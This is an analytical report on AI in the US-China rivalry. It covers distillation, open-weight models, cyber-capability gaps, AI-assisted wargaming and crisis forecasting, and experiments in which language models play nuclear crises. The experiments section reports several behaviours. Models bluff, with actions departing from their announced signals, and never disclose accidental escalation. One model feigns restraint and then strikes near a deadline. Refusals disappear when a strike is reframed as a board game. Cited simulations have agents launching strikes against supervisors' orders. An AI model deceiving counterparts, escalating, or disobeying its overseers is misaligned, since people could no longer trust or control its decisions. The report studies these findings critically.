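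It is harder to establish how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation than whether they did it. The agencies call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models, and say that DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it took. But the figure of sixteen million exchanges measures traffic, and a company could learn a lot or very little from them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, the stage that refines a model for particular tasks, and so delays intermediate updates. A model's basic abilities come from pretraining, which needs enormous computing power that copied text cannot replace.

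### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

Chinese developers gain a lot commercially by publishing their models' weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a cycle in which free weights and low prices attract users, whose improvements attract more users. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. Luong thinks this openness also helps Chinese laboratories stay near the frontier despite having less computing power.

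The House committees see a state strategy behind the open release of Chinese models. They cite an instruction from China's cabinet to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state academy researchers' writing about creating lasting dependence through cheap exports. These documents show that officials want foreigners to rely on Chinese models, but not that developers publish because officials told them to. Alibaba kept its November flagship closed, which makes much more sense if the company was trying to make money than if it had a duty to the state to publish. New Chinese licences also require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

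Some American companies now use Chinese models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's in customer support, and Anysphere built the main model for its Cursor programming tool on one from Moonshot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The committees want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Such a ban could protect American agencies, but it wouldn't affect copies that other people have already downloaded. Export orders like the one against Anthropic are also much less effective if customers can switch to an open model.

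The US government has more influence over future Chinese models than over those already released. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 missed its expected November release, and a source told Reuters that new American limits on overseas data centres could delay it until 2027. VOA cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who said the time between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign computing power. Both predictions come from anonymous sources, and Huawei's chips may replace some of the lost computing power. Triolo expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

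### How far behind Chinese models are

The best public measurement of the gap between open models and the closed frontier covers only cyber ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in 2026, found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's internal tests of open models from most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

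AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older, and V4-Pro matched one five months older. The second tested how far models could carry out an attack on a simulated company network on their own. The main attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier even when it was new, so the headline range understates how far DeepSeek trails on longer attacks. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and the networks have no active defenders.

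AISI warns that the results do not cover other abilities or predict whether open models will soon match the big advance that Mythos Preview made in April. A later British and American test found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at attacking software, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In September an unnamed American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The House committees use this to argue that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But Mythos Preview was then five months old, so the developer's report implies a lag similar to the one AISI had measured. Public weights are the greater worry, because nobody can restrict access to an open model the way Anthropic could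 restrict Mythos Preview.

The gap matters less to many users because the Chinese models are cheaper. AISI estimated that one long attack run cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. For tasks that both V4-Pro and Anthropic's models can do, an attacker or a small business could run V4-Pro dozens of times for the price of one run with Anthropic's.

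### Refusing, suing and criticising the state

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and the government punished it. No comparable refusal by a Chinese frontier AI company has become public. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, so a company has little legal ground to refuse a request. A company might still delay, claim technical problems or do the work badly, and outsiders would probably never hear about it. American companies cannot refuse everything either, as Anthropic's quick compliance with the export order showed. The difference is largest for military contracts, which an American company can turn down without losing its right to operate.

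China and the United States differ more clearly in what companies can challenge in court. Chinese companies can sue government agencies over many ordinary decisions, but not over state acts concerning defence and foreign affairs, so a lawsuit like Anthropic's is unlikely to be heard there. Yet Hesai, the Chinese sensor maker, was able to challenge the Pentagon in an American court and win on the question of notice.

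Criticising the government in public is dangerous for a Chinese executive. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later the authorities halted the record share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, and the following April they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. The speech may not have been the only reason, because regulators had real concerns about Ant's lending. Ma largely disappeared from public life for some time. Amodei's public criticism of his government also provoked retaliation, but Lin ruled the retaliation unlawful, and Amodei has continued to publish essays about what Washington should do.

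## What is claimed for AGI in simulating and forecasting conflict

Military writers in both China and the United States expect AI to change how states judge and plan wars. A government that believed this would pay or threaten a company far more to get a model that could predict an enemy's actions than to get one that handles routine paperwork. The boldest claims concern systems that do not exist yet, and the people running existing programmes promise much less.

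### From a "virtual Bismarck" to the last human order

Amodei lists strategic advice as one of four ways a state could use powerful AI to seize or extend power, alongside autonomous weapons, surveillance and propaganda. He imagines a "virtual Bismarck", after the statesman who unified Germany through short wars and careful alliances. It could make the other three tools more effective and probably devise others that he has not thought of. Amodei offers no experiment to support this. The kind of AI he assumes would give excellent strategic advice almost by definition, but he does not examine how much even excellent advice would help in a war. He also finds it hard to say what limits should apply, because a democracy could use the same advice to defend itself.

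*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), published a year earlier in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, is more sceptical. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng both work at China's National Defense University, and Hu was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They disagree with scholars who expect AGI to make war rarer or end it. That expectation follows from the historian Geoffrey Blainey's view that wars start because states misjudge each other's strength or will, since AGI could prevent many such mistakes. Rong and Hu point out that some wars have other causes, and that an opaque system nobody has used in battle would create new uncertainty. They add that a precise prediction might make leaders confident enough to take a desperate gamble.

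Rong and Hu ask whether simulations could one day settle a war before it begins, but do not answer. They are more confident that AGI cannot grasp the practical side of war, but offer little argument for this. PLA Daily's editors check articles against party and military positions, but that does not make this article official doctrine. Its English translator found no follow-up to it, as Chinese military writers turned to practical matters such as deploying DeepSeek.

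Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) at the Georgia Institute of Technology are more confident. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, they argue that language models are rapidly approaching expert human ability in strategic planning and "will one day surpass it". They reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames. The prediction appears in the abstract of their October 2025 revision but not in the abstract of the original version from a month earlier. In the original, they also say that the field has no standard way to measure how well an AI player performs over a long task. Without such a measure, it is hard to show that models are near expert level.

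James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College writing in a personal capacity, makes the strongest claim. In *Humanity’s Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he predicts that AI will entirely control the decisive early battles of wars after 2030, and that any military that keeps humans in the loop will lose. Officers and AI systems would test a plan in thousands of simulations before the war. The commander's instructions, perhaps tens of thousands of pages long, would then guide the AGI for the rest of the war. Lacey concedes that such a system might collapse in a situation outside its training data, but he seems to underestimate this weakness, because a competent enemy would try to create such situations.

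### What GenWar Lab and similar programmes promise

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) does research for the US military and has set up GenWar Lab to bring language models into wargames. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) describes three parts of the lab. In GenWar TTX, commanders and civilian leaders play through a crisis with AI agents that act as their advisers or as enemy leaders. In GenWar Sim, players type orders in ordinary language, and software translates them into instructions for AFSIM, a government-owned combat simulation that uses physics-based models to calculate the results. GenWar X is for experiments, including ones with AI personas that imitate particular adversaries.

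The second part has an advantage over a plain chatbot because physics, rather than the language model, determines whether a missile reaches its target. A person or a language model still has to judge whether a president will back down after the missile hits.

APL promotes its AI wargames mainly for their speed. Human wargames are slow to design and referee, so organisers seldom replay them. APL hopes to run hundreds in days and look for patterns in the results. Players can also go back a turn and try another move if an expert rules one unrealistic. But Kevin Mather, who heads the lab, said in Army Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025) that "we won't remotely claim" the AI players make optimal decisions. He offers "70% to 80% solutions" that help people learn faster. NextGenDefense reports that APL is adapting its tools to run on classified networks, where they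 could use secret data to model enemy behaviour more precisely.

The armed services have similar projects. The Air Force first used its WarMatrix system in a two-week wargame that involved more than 150 people and ended on 27 March 2026, according to *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* (Jamison, 2026). People still made the decisions, while WarMatrix brought together data and models and recorded who decided what and on what evidence.

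The Naval War College's Global 21 wargame had over 700 participants and ran for nine days of 20 hours each. Analysts gave the game's data to an Air Force AI system and several language models, then compared the findings with their own. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, published by the college, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk conclude that the tools are improving but cannot yet handle such complex data. They found that AI tools can struggle to identify which player decisions mattered and which events in the combat were important. The tools on the college's secure network may have been weaker than the best commercial models. But they worked from written records of a game whose organisers knew what both sides were doing, and a forecaster in a real war would not have such records.

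### Four claims that need different tests

People who say that AI can "simulate conflict" may mean any of four things.

| Claim | A fair test | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI can produce plausible play | Experts read records of human and AI games without knowing which is which | Players find the game absorbing |
| AI can reproduce human decisions | Models and real officials face the same scenario, and researchers compare the full spread of choices | The average choice is similar |
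| AI can predict real events | Researchers record dated probabilities in advance and score them over many events | One game happens to resemble a later crisis |
| AI can find better strategies than experts | AI plays strong human opponents, and its plans then work in field trials | AI beats a simulation's built-in opponent |

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. A good thriller writer can invent a plausible crisis without being able to predict one, and a statistical model might predict coups quite well but be unable to command an army. The second and fourth claims can even conflict, because a system that finds moves no general would think of is a poor stand-in for an enemy general.

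For the most part, GenWar Lab needs only believable AI opponents, which can make officers think harder even if no real enemy would act that way. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, proposes training models to represent different stakeholders, because generals and National Security Council staff rarely have a day free to play. If analysts then used the results to learn what those officials would do, they would need evidence that the models make the same choices as the officials. Benjamin Jensen, a CSIS researcher, told Defense News, in an article carried by Army Times, that most commonly used models have not had enough testing on strategy and statecraft.

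In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) reject the use of language models as players in wargames. They say that the purpose of a wargame is to study human judgement under pressure, including how players reason and argue with one another, so games between language models produce data only about language models. They would rather use AI to write scenarios, suggest how an enemy might respond and sort through hundreds of pages of notes. Their warning is sound for current models but too strong as a general principle. If a model had matched human players across many varied games, its choices in a new game would be some evidence of what people would do. Researchers have begun comparing models with human players in invented crises.

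One way around the problem is to include human players. In-Q-Tel, an investment organisation that works with US intelligence agencies, built Snow Globe, a system in which language models play open-ended wargames. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes games in which people played with or against the system's simulated personas to learn how humans and AI might work together on intelligence work.

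Being able to repeat a game hundreds of times does not settle the second or third claim either. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, by analysts who run AI wargames themselves, argues that most games described as scientific have too few runs and controls to support firm conclusions. AI can easily supply the extra runs. But if a model is wrong about how Chinese leaders think, running the game a thousand times will make the results more precise without correcting the error.

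The fourth claim has the longest history. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started a programme called Gamebreaker, which used AI to find imbalances and exploitable rules in simulations. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), the hope was that software able to play a game millions of times could find strategies a human commander would overlook. But some of those strategies may work only because the simulation is wrong. A fleet might win every game by exploiting an error in how the simulation models fuel. Finding the error would help the simulation's designers, but an admiral who copied the fleet's tactics would put real ships in danger.

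A more direct test was due to run from 1 December 2026 until April 2027. The Marine Corps planned to pit service members, civilian officials and contractors against an AI opponent in simulated battles with drone swarms and carrier groups, according to *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026). The announcement described the tournament as a step towards bringing "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, into wargames. A clear win for the AI would show that it plays one commercial simulation better than the people who entered. It would provide little evidence about chatbots, because the system's maker, Strategy Robot, uses computational game theory, and even less about diplomacy.

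### Why wars resist forecasting

An enemy's intentions are often hidden. Panda and Reddie note that governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on threats being believed. Officials discuss their doubts in private, and those discussions rarely reach training data. An intelligence agency could add intercepted messages and secret reports, which is one reason to put these tools on classified networks. This would help reveal what a leader had already decided, but it couldn't reveal a decision the leader had not yet made.

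There are also few comparable wars for a model to learn from, and more computing power does not change that. Weather forecasters can check each forecast the next day and learn from thousands of them. No two states have fought a nuclear war with each other, and even conventional wars between major powers are rare and differ in their weapons, alliances and leaders. A model can learn from smaller crises, but someone then has to judge how far those lessons apply to a larger war.

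People react to forecasts, too. A warning of an invasion may lead the defender to reinforce the border and deter the attack, which makes a good forecast look wrong. A government that learns its neighbour is likely to mobilise may mobilise first and start the crisis it feared. The forecaster would have to predict what happens after people read the forecast, including how each side expects the other to respond.

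In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Perry World House, 2025), the political scientist Weisiger applies a related argument to planning. Adversaries in war learn to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can advance through either of two valleys and the defender can hold only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker will meet the defending army half the time, however clever the attacker is. Better intelligence helps only if it reveals how the coin landed. Weisiger concludes that even a perfect intelligence would lose fairly often.

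He gives the German conquest of France in 1940 as an example. Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come, but if French and British generals had realized this sooner and moved forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and surrounded the German army. AGI might identify the best option available, but that option could still fail.

Planning cannot eliminate the physical losses of fighting. A very accurate simulation might find the way through a prepared defence with the fewest losses, but Weisiger points out that those losses may still be extremely heavy. Each new weapon also provokes countermeasures. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and simple nets, so an army that relied on AI-controlled machines would have to keep replacing them. Winning battles may also not be enough to achieve a war's political aims. The United States did not lack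 military power in Afghanistan and Iraq, but it still failed to impose the governments it wanted there.

Weisiger makes a good case against easy victories between well-armed rivals. That case is weaker against Amodei's scenario, in which one side has AI that can also speed up weapons research and production and the other has nothing comparable. Amodei compares such a conflict to a war between humans and mice. Weisiger accepts that AI would widen the gap between advanced militaries and the rest, which would leave small countries without nuclear weapons more vulnerable. A state also does not need certainty to benefit from better strategy. An AI adviser that slightly improved its odds in every dispute could benefit it greatly over decades.

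### When a shared forecast could prevent a war

Blainey's theory suggests that a system able to forecast wars well would make peace easier, and a simple bargaining model shows when that is true. The standard version comes from James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AGI could end nuclear vulnerability. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting. States may still fail to reach it if they disagree about who would win.

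Two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes all of it and each side suffers losses worth 10. A thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning, so it values war at 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 and will not accept less than that in a settlement. B thinks A's chance is only 0.4. B therefore values war at 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 and will give A at most 50. They fight because no division gives both sides as much as they expect from war.

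Now suppose both trust a forecast that A's chance of winning is 0.55. A will accept 45 or more and B will give up to 65, so any settlement between 45 and 65 is better for both than war. The range is 20 wide because they save a combined 20 by not fighting. A settlement is therefore possible as long as A's estimate of its own chance is no more than 0.2 above B's estimate of A's chance.

The two states do not have to trust the forecast completely. If each moves its estimate a third of the way towards 0.55, A's falls to 0.65 and B's rises to 0.45. Both limits are then 55, so a deal is just possible.

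Even so, the forecast needs information that states guard closely, such as how many missiles work, what secret weapons exist, which allies would help and how many casualties each public would tolerate. Each state also has a reason to falsify the data it provides. If A could push the forecast from 0.55 to 0.65 by exaggerating its strength, the range of possible settlements would move from 45–65 to 55–75. B would therefore have to trust A's data as well as the model. Beijing would find it hard to trust a forecast from an American company that must obey orders from Washington. An open-weight model that both sides could run and examine would help with part of this problem, but it would not prove that the missile counts had not been falsified.

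Forecasts of who would win a war are hard to trust because they rarely build up a track record. A and B need to know the chance of victory if they fight, which is different from the chance that they will fight. If the forecast helps them settle, nobody learns who would have won. If they fight anyway, a single victory cannot show whether the right probability was 0.55 or 0.7. Correct predictions of smaller events, such as ceasefires and elections, might justify some trust in a model, but they would not prove that it could forecast the outcome of a major war.

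A government is more likely to keep its forecast secret than to share it. Secrecy can help or harm peace, depending on what the forecast is and who receives it.

| Who trusts which forecast of A's chance | A accepts at least | B offers at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has a forecast | 60 | 50 | No deal |
| Both trust 0.55 | 45 | 65 | A deal between 45 and 65 |
| Only A trusts 0.55 | 45 | 50 | A deal between 45 and 50 |
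| Only B trusts 0.55 | 60 | 65 | A deal between 60 and 65 |
| Only A trusts 0.8 | 70 | 50 | No deal, and a wider gap |

A private forecast helps when it makes an overconfident state less confident, though that state still has a reason to hide the bad news and keep bluffing, and the bluff may fail. Even an accurate forecast does harm when it raises one side's hopes and the other side does not believe it. Suppose both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.55, and A then secretly learned that it was 0.8. A would demand at least 70, but B would be willing to give only 65. Telling B the new figure would not help, because B would expect A to claim this whether or not it was true. A could prove the claim by showing how it would win, but if the plan depended on surprise, B would prepare for it and A would lose the advantage.

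AI could also change the costs of war, which affect the chances of peace as much as forecasts do. Rong and Hu expect AGI to lower these costs greatly, partly by letting states manipulate what enemies believe. If each side's costs fell from 10 to 4, the range of possible settlements would be only 8 wide, and the two sides could settle only if their forecasts differed by no more than 0.08. Better forecasts might then only offset the effect of lower costs. The costs that Weisiger thinks no planner can remove therefore help to keep the peace, because they give both sides a reason to settle.

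Rong and Hu also worry that AGI will favour the attacker, so that striking first becomes the best defence. A perfect forecast would not solve this problem. Suppose A and B both trust a system that gives A a 0.7 chance of winning if it attacks first and a 0.4 chance if B does. As in the original example, A will accept no less than 60 and B will give no more than 50. Neither state is mistaken this time, but no settlement exists that both prefer to attacking first. To make one possible, they would need to reduce the advantage of surprise, for instance by dispersing their forces or protecting them better.

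## Experiments in which language models play crises

Several research groups have put language models in charge of invented countries to see how they behave in a crisis. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five off-the-shelf models. In each simulation, one model ran eight nations for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers gave each action points for its severity and added them up to get an escalation score. The models tended to escalate, sometimes through arms races. All five models are long out of date, but later researchers have borrowed the design.

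The best-known recent experiment is reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, professor of strategy at King's College London. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. News reports then described the AI as "bloodthirsty". The paper's claims are more careful, and much of what it can show depends on the rules of the game.

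### How Payne's tournament worked

Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two invented states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads to Beta's 347, but only 16 army divisions to Beta's 140. The seven scenarios had different stakes, such as a mineral concession, the loyalty of allies or the survival of the government.

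In every turn each model went through three steps:

1. It assessed the situation, its opponent's honesty and its own skill at forecasting.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action and stated how confident it was.
3. It announced a public signal of what it intended to do, then privately chose an action, which did not have to match.

Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did.

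The models chose their actions from an escalation ladder, an ordered list that runs from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne's ladder has 30 options. Eight are concessions, one returns all forces to where they were before the crisis, eleven are diplomatic, economic or conventional military measures, and ten involve nuclear weapons. Payne's software gave each option a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, but the models saw only the descriptions.

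Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of raising the action by one to three rungs. Only the side whose action was raised learned that it was an accident. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that it had not meant to escalate.

### Wins with and without a deadline

Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won. This table excludes the three games in which a model played itself.

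| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced that it would act with restraint and then did so. Its opponents began to exploit this, and it lost every game. With a deadline, it behaved very differently. In one 20-turn game it acted cautiously for 18 turns, and Gemini then predicted that it would stick to conventional forces. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war.

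Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at the lower levels of the ladder, but in the middle it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time. These differences are more interesting than the fact that the models bluffed. Payne describes them as attempting deception spontaneously, which is a little generous, because the game required a separate signal and action, making bluffing an obvious move.

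Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards answers people rate highly. He thinks this training raises the model's threshold for violence without forbidding it, so the model can still turn to violence when defeat looms. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can check this. Whatever the cause, he warns, a developer that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended scenarios would have concluded that it was very cautious.

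### Signalling, use and all-out war

Press accounts often conflate three things: signalling that nuclear weapons might be used, using them on a battlefield, and attacking cities. Payne's paper gives the rates below. Those for an individual model are shares of its 14 appearances, with a game against itself counting as two.

| Level reached | Share of games | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
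| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% (both sides in 95%) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" or higher | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic attack or higher | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | Three occurrences, two of them accidental | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The second row probably overstates how often anyone fired a nuclear weapon. Payne counts every action from a limited strike upwards, but two of the higher-ranked actions are only threats, one to destroy cities and the other a final warning. Three times in the tournament, a side threatened strategic attack before either side had used a nuclear weapon. Accidents may also have pushed some actions past the threshold for being counted. Payne gives no separate count of games with a deliberate strike, so it is safest to say that in 95 per cent of games at least one side reached a limited strike or a higher-ranked action.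 Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

Even specialists have mixed up the figures. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side did in all of them, but Panda and Reddie gave 95 per cent as the figure for at least one side. In an essay for King's College London, Payne himself wrote that opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a tactical nuclear strike. In the paper, 25 per cent is the rate for all nuclear-level actions, including signals. For tactical use and above, the main text gives 18 per cent and an appendix gives 14 per cent, or 4 cases out of 28. All three de-escalation rates are low, so it still holds that opponents rarely de-escalated, but no single figure deserves much weight.

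No model chose any of the eight concessions, not even a symbolic gesture. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest option any of them chose was to return forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of choices. Payne finds this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

### How much 21 games can show

Tactical use occurred in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent. If the games were independent, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 76 to 99.9 per cent, and the interval for the 16 games with a threat of strategic attack would run from about 53 to 92 per cent. Even these wide ranges are too narrow, because the games were not independent. Three models played one another repeatedly in seven scenarios, so a quirk of one model could affect 13 of the 21 games. The one game without tactical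 use appears to be the one GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns. A tournament with more games of that sort would have produced a much lower rate of tactical use.

The deadline results come from even fewer games. GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against other models. If deadlines had made no difference, chance would have split those wins this unevenly between games with and without a deadline about 6 per cent of the time. Its change in behaviour is better evidence that deadlines mattered. It reached the tactical threshold in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one, a difference that chance would produce about three times in a thousand. Both calculations again assume independence.

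GPT-5.2's behaviour did change, but the deadline may not have been the cause, because Payne built deadlines into particular scenarios, some of which also had higher stakes. The contest over minerals is the most useful case because its briefing threatens economic loss, not national destruction, and GPT-5.2 still reached the tactical threshold both times. This suggests that the deadline, or perhaps the winner-take-all rule, caused the change. A fairly small experiment that ran each scenario with and without a deadline would separate these two explanations.

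Payne accepts that the tournament is too small for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently. The version of Claude he used dated from May 2025, and developers have since replaced all three models.

### Rules that reward escalation

In Payne's game, the side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won outright. A model that made concessions while its opponent pressed on would lose ground every turn. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score, and the two sides could not both win by settling. The models could see past actions and the resulting balance of territory, so they had plenty of opportunity to work out what the game rewarded. The complete absence of concessions is much less surprising under these rules than it would be in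 a game that rewarded both sides for peace.

The briefings also encouraged escalation. In the First Strike scenario, Payne told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive and that the other faced annihilation. The Regime Survival briefing mentioned the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using nuclear weapons, but added that "all options must be considered". The three all-out wars all happened in these two scenarios. A model that attacks after such a briefing may be following the briefing as much as showing aggression.

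Payne's best reply is that the same rules and briefings produced very different play. GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself without any nuclear use, while Claude's game against itself ended in seven turns. Claude also noted significant gaps in the intelligence in the First Strike briefing, opened by returning its forces to their starting positions, and eventually won. These results are good evidence that the models differ, but they don't show how often any of them would escalate in a game with different rewards, still less in an actual crisis.

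### Other scenarios, models and wordings

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), a larger test, put eight frontier models through expert-written scenarios about crisis escalation, arms control, the spread of nuclear weapons and efforts to prevent it. The models almost never chose to use nuclear weapons, though they chose nuclear threats far more often. These results fit a strong nuclear taboo, whereas Payne had found little evidence of one.

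The two results may not conflict. The benchmark used different models, and its scenarios may not punish restraint the way Payne's territory rule does. Finding out would require running the same models in both. For now, Payne's 95 per cent seems specific to his game and those three models, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the rate at which AI resorts to nuclear weapons.

In the benchmark, answers also often changed between runs, and the most escalatory models were among the least consistent. A model's behaviour in a crisis often did not carry over to arms control. Telling the model which country it represented changed its choices more than adding sentences that urged a nuclear strike did. An analyst who wants a model to play China may therefore get whatever the training data associates with China, which could be a stereotype.

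Differences between models also matter to a defence ministry because switching models could change how its software describes a crisis, without anyone deciding on a new policy. This may have happened when the Pentagon moved its classified work from Claude to other companies' models in 2026. We can't tell from these experiments, because nobody has run them on the versions the Pentagon uses.

Earlier benchmarks covered foreign policy more broadly. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) measured the diplomatic preferences of seven models over 400 scenarios. This format covers far more situations than a tournament can, but the model answers a fixed question and never faces an opponent's reply. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) instead kept Rivera's format of simulated nations but replaced the invented countries with realistic regional conflicts. It tested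 for legal risk, harm to civilians and regional bias as well as escalation.

Small changes in wording can matter too. Language models normally include some randomness in their answers, controlled by a setting called temperature. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that lowering the temperature made answers to the same crisis more consistent. But a low temperature does not remove the variation that comes from phrasing, and two officers will rarely phrase a question identically. The study therefore tested rewordings separately, including some that kept the same meaning. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) cites research in which models framed the same international tensions differently in different languages.

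*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that the wording of a question affected whether models would answer it. Its scenario has two countries competing for a resource called "oranium". Only one of them has nuclear weapons, so it can destroy the other without fear of retaliation. The researchers scripted nine rounds of rising tension and let the model decide only the last. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the researchers described the same decision as a move in a board game.

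A model may be more willing to launch when it identifies the situation as a game than when it treats it as real, so the experiments could exaggerate the danger. But a safeguard that disappears when someone mentions a board game would offer little protection on a military network, where staff regularly run wargames. Meeting the Pentagon's request for models with "minimal refusal rates" would remove even that safeguard.

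Researchers have also looked for ways to reduce escalation by the models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reused the format of 27 actions over 14 days and tested two simple changes that an ordinary user could make. Both gave promising early results. The researchers chose a small model without safety training because they expected it to escalate more, which made improvement easier to see. It is therefore unclear whether the same changes would help with a leading commercial model.

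Disobedience is a separate problem from aggression. A government could correct more easily for a model that is predictably too aggressive than for one that sometimes ignores instructions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a position paper arguing for regulation, cites simulations in which AI agents launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and in which better reasoning did not prevent this. It also raises the question of what would happen if two countries signed an arms control agreement and then each relied on its own model for decisions. The paper relies on other people's experiments, which had artificial rules.

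### Models compared with human experts

None of these experiments included people, so they cannot show whether the models escalate more than humans would in the same game. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or academic research, and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a fictional crisis set in 2026, in which small Chinese militia boats surround an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan.

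The game had two moves. In the first, teams set rules for opening fire and decided how to use a new AI weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and the teams planned a response. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China wanted to escalate. They then gave the same material to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which played separately from the people. Each model wrote out the discussion and decisions of a six-person team, in 80 simulated games per set-up.

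| Players | Actions, out of 21, chosen about as often as by the experts | Aggressive second move after an aggressive first | Aggressive second move after a restrained first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

"About as often" means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, which doesn't show that the rates were the same. Even so, the agreement is considerable. The experts' and the models' responses also both varied with China's attitude, and in most cases neither varied with the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. These old models would have been some help to someone who only wanted a rough idea of which options a team of American experts would discuss.

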